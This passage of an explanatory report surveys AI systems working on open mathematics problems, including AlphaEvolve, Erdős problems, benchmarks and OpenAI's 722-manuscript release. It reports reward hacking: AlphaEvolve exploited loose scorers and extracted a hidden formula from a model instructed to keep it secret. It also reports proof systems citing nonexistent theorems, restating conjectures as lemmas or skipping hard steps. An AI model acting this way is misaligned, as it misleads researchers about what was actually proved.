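One such improvement was to the record for the difference basis problem. A difference basis for n is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. For example, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6, which gives 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record used 128 integers to cover every number up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but beat it substantially after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

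AlphaEvolve clearly failed on some problems. One was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without help, and 380 in the same time after a hint that the sequence should be roughly multiplicative. It also failed to find counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, but this is weak evidence about its ability because the conjectures may be true.

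Other methods soon improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. Mathematicians raised the sum–difference exponent to 1.173077, using methods closer to the construction that AlphaEvolve had beaten. For a problem about splitting a factorial into large factors, integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, gave exact answers where AlphaEvolve had, in many cases, only come close. On another autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound to 0.8962, Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961. Such records often reflect how much effort people have put into a problem so far.

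Such searches now take little effort. For a few dollars, the cheapest language model could beat the earlier bound for the autocorrelation constant in the table. Open-source systems have followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, a March 2026 system that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites. *CodeEvolve* (2025) claims to match or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparisons are its developers' own, but they suggest that the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

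### Loose scorers

A search optimises its score, which may not measure what people intended. In their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a function with certain properties, which their scorer estimated by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong, so its scores were impossibly high.

A second case concerned the fewest triangles that a graph, a network of points and connecting lines, can contain when a given fraction of all pairs of points are joined. Alexander Razborov had already found the exact curve relating the two quantities. To test whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it, the researchers had it produce 100 graphs, plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line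 between two points on it passes through combinations that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the area smaller than the true minimum. The researchers then replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for all graphs, and AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve.

In an artificial guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that was instructed not to reveal it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model repeated the formula in its answer.

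In the first two cases the researchers could recognise a false result because a theorem ruled it out. On an open problem, a faulty scorer could produce a number that beats the record without breaking any known limit, and the error would look like a discovery, so someone has to check the final object by a separate, exact method. For the sphere problem in the table, AlphaEvolve's computer arithmetic left tiny overlaps, and a mathematical argument was needed to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

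A correct score can still be misleading. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve found sets that seemed to beat a long-standing exponent. Further analysis suggested that the advantage arose only because the sets were fairly small, and would disappear for larger ones.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of the insight came from how people set up the problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly. In one experiment that used very little advice, the researchers wanted small Nikodym sets in a finite plane. AlphaEvolve did poorly until they told it what size was achievable, without telling it how to achieve it. It then immediately found much better sets and eventually matched that size.

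The way a search is scored can also give it a hint. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad whenever the grid's side length was a perfect square. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every size, but the researchers scored the methods only on perfect squares. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 essentially the same hint in words.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours of this preparation per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The difference may be that mathematicians can often find exactly what to optimise in a paper, while other users have to work that out.

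The language model contributes variety and knowledge. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and doubt that it used much context about the problem. Cheap models were good enough for AlphaEvolve on an easy problem, and adding some to a run with expensive ones could help, perhaps because their suggestions were more varied. On the harder Nikodym problem, a cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Some of the knowledge is recall. When AlphaEvolve searched for the best function for a famous inequality, it guessed the bell-shaped Gaussian curve within a couple of steps, which is retrieval on the six-level scale.

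Other results are harder to attribute to recall or advice. AlphaEvolve improved several records for placing points in a three-dimensional grid so that no five lie on a sphere or a plane, even though the earlier search had used faster hardware. The researchers think AlphaEvolve succeeded by trying thousands of unusual search methods until one happened to suit the problem. No person chose that method, but it is also hard to identify a single idea behind it.

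People found some of the most reusable ideas by studying the output afterwards. AlphaEvolve's first construction of Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces. The researchers simplified these by hand, added a probabilistic argument and obtained a better bound, which became the basis of a paper by Tao. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's examples suggested that an inequality held for more pairs of constants than the researchers had thought. They then realised that they had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero, and conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved.

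Machines can do some of this interpretation too. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. In this case the space is finite, with three coordinates that are each whole numbers modulo a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Google's Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. The construction improved on earlier work only in the lower-order terms. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it, and the construction was close to one already in the literature.

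Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of standard ideas, but where finding the right combination would have taken too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. On this view, most of its successes recombine known ideas to solve problems where the main obstacle was labour. The 512-vector cap set is a stronger candidate for a new device, since FunSearch built it without instructions for combining smaller cap sets, but even that construction is closely related to the Hill cap.

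### Problems without a graded score

FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast scoring program, a score that rewards small improvements, and a program skeleton with one part left to fill in. AlphaEvolve can wait hours for a score and rewrite whole programs, but it still depends on a score that rewards small improvements. Proofs usually don't have one, because a checker accepts or rejects a proof without measuring how close a failed attempt came. Definitions and research questions don't have a checker either.

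This also limits what these systems can do even on the problems that suit them. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 fit around a central one in 11 dimensions, but it doesn't rule out more. The best known upper bound is 868, and lowering it requires an argument about every possible arrangement. A construction can sometimes complete the proof of a general theorem, as in AlphaEvolve's results in complexity theory, but someone must first prove that such a construction would be enough.

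People can invent a graded score for a yes-or-no question, but a nearly perfect score may not be evidence for either answer. One example concerns the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three on a line, that guarantees some k of them form a convex polygon. This number is 2^(k−2) + 1 for k = 4, 5 and 6, but for larger k mathematicians have proved only that it is at least that large. AlphaEvolve searched for arrangements of 2^(k−2) + 1 points with no such polygon, scoring each arrangement by how many it contained. It got the count down to one for every k up to 8. Existing proofs show that the last polygon is unavoidable for k up to 6, but for 7 and 8 a count of one doesn't indicate whether a counterexample to the formula is close or impossible.

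## What did AI contribute to the Erdős problems?

The polygon problem that AlphaEvolve did not settle is number 107 in a catalogue of questions that Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the catalogue as a website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the catalogue held 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Some are central to number theory or combinatorics, while others had attracted little attention before Bloom listed them. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom and his contributors know of no solution.

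Terence Tao started a public wiki page that tracks what AI has done with these problems. It separates several kinds of contribution:

- AI solves a problem alone, and nobody has found a comparable result in the literature.
- AI solves a problem, but its proof builds on published work or turns out to stand beside an earlier solution.
- People and AI solve a problem together.
- AI finds an existing solution by searching the literature.
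- AI formalizes a proof that people already had.

An entry can change category when someone finds an old paper. The page also warns against treating its entries as a score. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, and many had received so little effort that their age is almost no evidence of how hard they are. Some problem statements leave out a condition, so a trivial answer satisfies the wording. People rarely report failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from the list of successes.

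Later projects have run into the same difficulties. *h1* (2026), a paper on a system that writes Lean proofs, lists eight conjectures that the system proved, two of them only after their statements were corrected. In late November, a website called Left to Solve, where volunteers have their AI agents work on open problems, claimed 2,616 solutions within days of its launch. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some of the proofs answer misstated questions.

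### Problem 339

Every natural number is a sum of four squares, counting zero as a square. Problem 339 concerns any set that, like the squares, gives every natural number as a sum of some fixed number r of its members. The question is whether the sums of r distinct members must still make up a positive proportion of the natural numbers.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney browsing Bloom's site in October 2025. That month OpenAI's GPT-5, given a problem as stated on the site, found that Norbert Hegyvári, François Hennecart and Alain Plagne had proved in 2003 that the answer was yes. Anyone could check this by reading their paper. GPT-5's contribution was retrieval, which is the lowest level of originality but is useful because relevant results can be hard to find. Google's Gemini found a remark deep in a 1981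 paper that settled Problem 1089 without mentioning Erdős's question.

### Problem 728

Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!, with a+b larger than n by at least a given multiple of log n. Read literally, the problem is trivial, because the two products are equal when b = n. Contributors to the site therefore reconstructed what Erdős and his co-authors probably meant and required a and b to stay well below n.

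In January 2026 Kevin Barreto gave the repaired problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle turned its argument into a Lean proof. Tao called the solution more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt. The argument sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The task is then to find m and k, with k about as large as a multiple of log m, such that the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m). The proof compares how often each prime p divides the two sides:

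- By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p.
- If p is larger than 2k, it divides at most one of the numbers m+1, …, m+k. Suppose p^j is the highest power of p dividing m+i. Then the last j digits of m in base p are all p−1, except that the final one is p−i. Each of these digits is more than half of p, so doubling m produces at least j carries, which is enough.
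- For smaller primes, a counting argument shows that some m has plenty of carries for all of them at once, while none of the numbers near m is divisible by an unusually high power of any of them.

Lean checked the proof, and people on the site judged whether the formal statement matched the intended problem. They found no earlier proof of the result, but found similar results with similar proofs. The method was very close to one Carl Pomerance published in 2015. The proof was new, but on the six-level scale it is an application of a known method.

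### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. Erdős showed in 1935 that the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a of any primitive set is below some fixed bound. Problem 1196 asks whether the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows, when every member is larger than x. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in the subject, had proved a bound of about 1.4.

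According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model produced a proof of the full conjecture. Since Erdős's paper, specialists had usually begun by translating such questions into probability, using the proportion of numbers that are multiples of each a. The model instead left the question in its original analytic number theory terms and used the von Mangoldt function Λ, which equals log p at every positive power of a prime p and 0 elsewhere. The function is standard, but specialists had not thought to use it this way on this problem.

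A random walk helps explain why it works. From a number n, move to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where q is a prime power that divides n. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each and to 4 with probability 44%. With a suitable random starting point, the chance of passing through a large number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n). Every number on the path divides the ones before it, so the path can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1, apart from a small error.

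Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others wrote a paper on the method. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how an AI harness then formalized it, including its consequences for two related conjectures, Problems 164 and 1217. The proof passes a first version of Thurston's test because people quickly reused its way of thinking. It is at least a recombination, and the choice of weights is arguably a new device.

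### AlphaProof Nexus

These three cases are known because they succeeded. To measure a success rate, researchers have to choose the problems in advance and report the failures too. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection. The system solved nine, or 2.5%.

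The system starts from a Lean file that contains the conjecture and a placeholder for the proof. A language model edits the file, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. The full version can also send smaller gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a population of partial proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Because Lean doesn't score failed proofs, a cheaper language model compares the partial proofs and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess.

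Problem 125 illustrates the level of the results. It concerns the set A of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the set B defined the same way in base 4. The problem is whether the share of numbers that are the sum of a member of A and a member of B stays above some fixed positive level, however far one counts. When a power of 3 and a power of 4 nearly coincide at about N, the members of A below N reach only about N/2 and those of B only about N/3, so no sum falls between roughly 5N/6 and N. The system's proof repeats this kind of thinning at many scales to show that the share falls towards zero along certain values of N. The proof combines elementary ideas well but doesn't need a new theory.

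The nine statements include parts and variants of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom work out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they belong to seven problems, four of which the system unambiguously resolved. Problem 125 and one part of Problem 741 originally used the word "density" without specifying which kind. After the system found proofs for one reading, the site's wording changed, and the system then resolved the amended versions.

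Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding the cost of the failures. In a sample of failures, the system often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the conjecture. It also cited nonexistent theorems as established results. A basic version, with only the language model and Lean, later solved all nine statements too, but cost more on some of the hardest. AlphaProof alone solved none. The researchers compared the versions only on problems that the full system had already solved, so they can't tell how many of the other 344 the basic version would have solved.

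AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026) then gave newer, general-purpose models up to $50 per conjecture, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same set. This comparison may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only AlphaProof Nexus proofs that passed a manual review of the statement and the literature. Many of these conjectures also have uncertain mathematical importance, so even a high score on them is weak evidence about conceptual breakthroughs.

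### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because its problems were uneven. For Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, he selected 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All were open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

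A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
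| 74 | Can a graph be arbitrarily close to two-colourable in all its finite parts and still need infinitely many colours? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers always involve far more than log n primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Does every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 describe how many edges a graph can have while avoiding some two-colourable graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

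Adamczewski and Bloom report the cost of the benchmark run, roughly $20,000, separately from the cost of all the attempts together, which was over $220,000. Astra completed another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none of them. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded Astra's disproof of Problem 1 from the official score because it had cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

Requiring AI to write proofs in Lean may hide some of its mathematical ability. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof about the unit distance problem. The formal version of this proof ran to 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof used.

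Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive integers can be if all its subsets have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, but other sets can have a slightly smaller largest member. For n = 4, the largest member of {3, 5, 6, 7} is 7, compared with 8 for the powers of two. Erdős conjectured that the reduction could never exceed a constant factor. Astra used matrices with ever smaller determinants to construct sets for which the reduction exceeds any constant factor.

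Problem 548 is a 1962 conjecture of Erdős and Vera Sós that every graph with n vertices and more than (k−2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices. The AI's proof is short enough to outline.

- Let the graph have m edges. List its vertices in every possible order, and in each list count the vertices joined to the first one. The total is 2m(n−1)!, because each vertex comes first in (n−1)! lists and each edge counts at both of its ends.
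- Fix a tree with k vertices. An induction shows that the total is at most (k−2)n!, plus the number of cases in which the part of the list up to the counted vertex contains a copy of the tree rooted at the first vertex.
- If the graph doesn't contain the tree, there are no such cases. So 2m(n−1)! is at most (k−2)n!, and m is at most (k−2)n/2.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This total shows how fast the state of the art advanced, but it isn't comparable to Astra's 3% because it combines attempts with different budgets and methods.

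### Autonomy and novelty

In January 2026, Tao observed that the more AI had contributed to a solution, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed standard techniques. Moderately complicated and novel ones came from people and AI working together, and in the most difficult papers AI helped only with secondary tasks such as code and references. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports his caution that this pattern was partly a selection effect, because autonomous systems are easy to run on hundreds of obscure problems, which often have simple solutions. He estimated that only 1% to 2% of the open problems were within easy reach of AI with minimal human help.

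AlphaProof Nexus's results in May fitted this pattern fairly well. The solution to Problem 1196 in April had already been an exception, since the model received only the problem statement and used a method new to specialists. In May an internal OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Astra's five solutions followed in September, again without human guidance. Most autonomous solutions may still be to easy problems, but by then the trade-off no longer limited how difficult a problem AI could solve autonomously.

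It is less clear how far the part of Tao's observation about novelty has failed. Adamczewski and Bloom expect solutions to most of their 68 conjectures to contain important new ideas, but warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the most difficult of Astra's five, and thinks it will take time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

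## How often do models solve problems that were not picked for their success?

Bloom chose his 68 conjectures before anyone knew which of them a model could solve. For most announcements, however, a company tries many problems and then reports the ones its model solved. Suppose one model solves 1% of 4,000 problems and another solves half of 80. Each produces 40 results to announce, and readers who see only those results can't tell which model has the higher success rate.

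In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. In a blog post of the same title, Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve. Leaving out failures also hides the full cost of each result. If nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, and all cost the same, a result costs ten times as much as the successful attempt alone.

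The second round of a project called First Proof reported both its failures and its costs, and had outside specialists check every answer.

### First Proof

First Proof gives AI systems questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published, so a model could not have read the answers. Each of the first two rounds had ten problems.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted problems from their own work, let anyone try them for a week and then released their proofs. They did not grade the answers or verify how much people had helped the models.

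OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that experts' feedback suggested at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed the proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Its researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts on some problems, so the result does not show that a model working alone can solve half of such problems. The model was also still in training. It solved two of the five problems when the researchers first tried it, and the others over the following days as it improved.

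For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves, with no human interaction and a 24-hour limit. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and a correct proof could not fail because of poor writing or missing citations.

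The selection process made the test harder for the models. Contributors first tried their questions on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of these models solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference that quickly gave the answer. The tested systems might therefore do better on a typical research question than they did here.

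| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil lost one problem to server errors, and timeouts seem to have damaged Momus's run. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, and the best single system passed six. The two harnesses built on GPT-5.5 Pro cost 27 and 41 times as much as a plain prompt, but one gained only a single extra pass and the other gained none. With only ten problems, five successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, even if the problems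 were a random draw.

The time a problem had taken people did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Problem 7, the only one that all four systems solved, had taken its authors a few hours. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. No system passed problem 10, which its contributor thought a strong graduate student could work out and write up in two or three weeks.

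Having a similar proof to follow helped the systems. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had already solved in print, and three systems succeeded by adapting his proof to the new setting. None made substantial progress on problem 4, where Larry Guth's proof depends on a new way to distinguish two similar questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The referees often saw a milder version of this fault, in solutions that worked through routine steps meticulously but passed over the hard one.

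On problems 3, 5 and 9, some systems found arguments that differed from the human ones. In problem 3, the easiest to explain, some weights add up to 1, and each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, those whose coins land heads add up to at least p with probability at least p.

- Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The total reaches p only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, and this is less than p.
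- Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. Both coins must land heads, which has probability p², again less than p.
- The difficult range is p up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to an old conjecture about sums of numbers.

ProofCouncil missed that connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. ProofCouncil's solution passed even though neither it nor the human proof settles every p up to 1/3, so a passing solution can be incomplete.

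Problem 5 is to determine whether a certain heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The human proof took four to five weeks and combined the skills of different specialists. ProofCouncil reached the same answer in a different way and proved a stronger intermediate result. Problem 9 is to find a way to count certain coefficients. Three systems each found a different formula, and all three differed from the human one.

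These arguments are good evidence that the systems did more than recall a proof. The organisers had also asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, so the test provides little evidence about questions that require a long theory or may have no accessible answer.

### Conjectures drawn at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took a random sample of open conjectures from OpenConjecture, their dataset drawn from recent mathematics preprints. The June version contained 1,924 conjectures after language models had filtered out those that seemed already settled. The researchers drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

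Each conjecture went through up to three passes. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper and could search the web. Conjectures it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. These two models received the earlier attempts but could not search the web. The researchers gave no mathematical hints.

| Pass | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Share with a proposed answer | Median cost per attempt |
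|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of 200 conjectures (62.5%), of which 70 were counterexamples and 55 were proofs. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each answer and accepted 84%, leaving about 105 accepted answers, or 52.5% of the conjectures. If every attempt had cost the median for its pass, the experiment would have cost about $400, or less than $4 per accepted answer.

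Jenne and colleagues did not have experts check the answers, and they warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved open problems. Expert checking could not raise the rate above 62.5%, because the models proposed no answer to 75 of the conjectures. The rate would fall to 39% if experts rejected a quarter of the 105 accepted answers, and to 26% if they rejected half. Experts might reject some because a model can repeat its own mistake when it reviews a proof, as NVIDIA's olympiad verifiers seem to have done.

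Nine of the correct proofs would not count as new solutions either, because a later preprint or a revision of the original paper had already settled the conjectures. Three of the nine did contain an independent argument. Without all nine, the reviewed rate is about 48%.

A counterexample can also be correct but refute only the wording of a conjecture, not the claim its authors intended. The models refuted some conjectures in combinatorics with a cycle of five points, and one in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Their answers sometimes described the conjecture as refuted "exactly as stated" and then listed conditions that would rescue it. In such cases the conjecture's authors had probably taken the missing condition for granted. The model reviewers judged this plausible for a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes, even though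 the prompts had asked for answers that fit the authors' intent.

The researchers also had models sort the accepted counterexamples into four novelty classes:

- An off-the-shelf example is on a specialist's usual list of things to try.
- A standard construction comes from such examples by the usual methods of the field.
- A nontrivial modification uses known ingredients but requires a choice that a routine search would miss.
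- A genuinely novel example introduces an object that does not reduce to known ingredients.

About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. On the six-level scale, both kinds are mostly applications. Five of the six accepted counterexamples from the third pass were nontrivial modifications. The conjectures they refuted had survived two earlier attempts, so the easy refutations had already been found.

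If a standard example disproves a conjecture, nobody had tested that conjecture very hard. Authors often put a conjecture in a paper because they expect someone to make progress on it, and they may not have tried to settle it themselves. Many of the random conjectures were still open because nobody had put in the work, and sometimes a few minutes of a competent person's attention would have been enough. This helps explain the contrast with Astra's 3% on Bloom's harder selection.

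The model also introduced no new definitions in 100 of the 125 proposed answers. Short proofs rarely need them, so this doesn't show that the models couldn't have made useful ones, but the sample contains little sign of the kind of work that produces frameworks.

Failed attempts looked misleadingly close to a solution. They typically contained five to eight statements with proofs, but attempts that were longer or had more proved statements were no more likely to lead to success in the next pass. Seven of the 11 third-pass proofs built on the earlier attempts, while the other four abandoned the earlier approach. One third-pass response reported that an inequality central to the previous attempt was false, though a reader could easily have thought that attempt was almost complete.

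### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. This rough number of attempts makes the release more informative than August's announcement.

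Dividing the 372 families of papers by 4,000 gives 9.3%. This is closer to a success rate than the 18% from dividing all 722 papers by 4,000, which counts some results more than once. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), which catalogues part of the release, lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science in just 40 families. The true rate could be higher than 9.3%, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved other problems. It could also be lower, because some families contain only partial solutions and some proofs may be wrong.

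A stricter count includes only results that a computer has checked. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results, or 4% of the problems tried. Even these count only if their formal statements match the intended ones.

A success rate means little unless we know what the 4,000 problems were. They could have resembled Bloom's selection, or a random draw from recent papers, or neither. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If they are right, the model helped determine which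 problems it was tested on, and its success rate would be a poor guide to how well it would answer other people's questions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI's figure for computing also leaves out the problems without a published result. The company says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the problems without a published result took as long, the total computing for each published family would be nearly 11 times as much. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

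### Errors and withdrawals

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), these revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and updated a citation.

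Infobae's later article reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the issues. If an internal audit found them, that would not be evidence that outside mathematicians could review so much material.

Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This counts only manuscripts in which someone found a problem worth correcting almost at once, so the share with problems may be higher. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative said that about 50% of the results were published without full verification. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

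Checking whether the results matter takes specialists too. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field of number theory and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. His experience suggests that a count of correct results would overstate the number that specialists want, though his 30 manuscripts were not a random sample.

The repository held 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. On 29 November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three and the Lean share at about 42%, though its article relied partly on reports from October. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs and corrections.

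OpenAI has announced other results separately. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three that it announced on 26 October, including a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI has not released that proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before publishing it. Mathematicians who met in London on 29 October warned that such secrecy could create an illusion of progress.

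## How were the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures refuted?

A success rate does not show whether a solution contained a new idea. Two refutations from 2026 are worth reading closely because the conjectures were famous and the arguments are short. In May an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's Claude, refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

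### Unit distances in a grid

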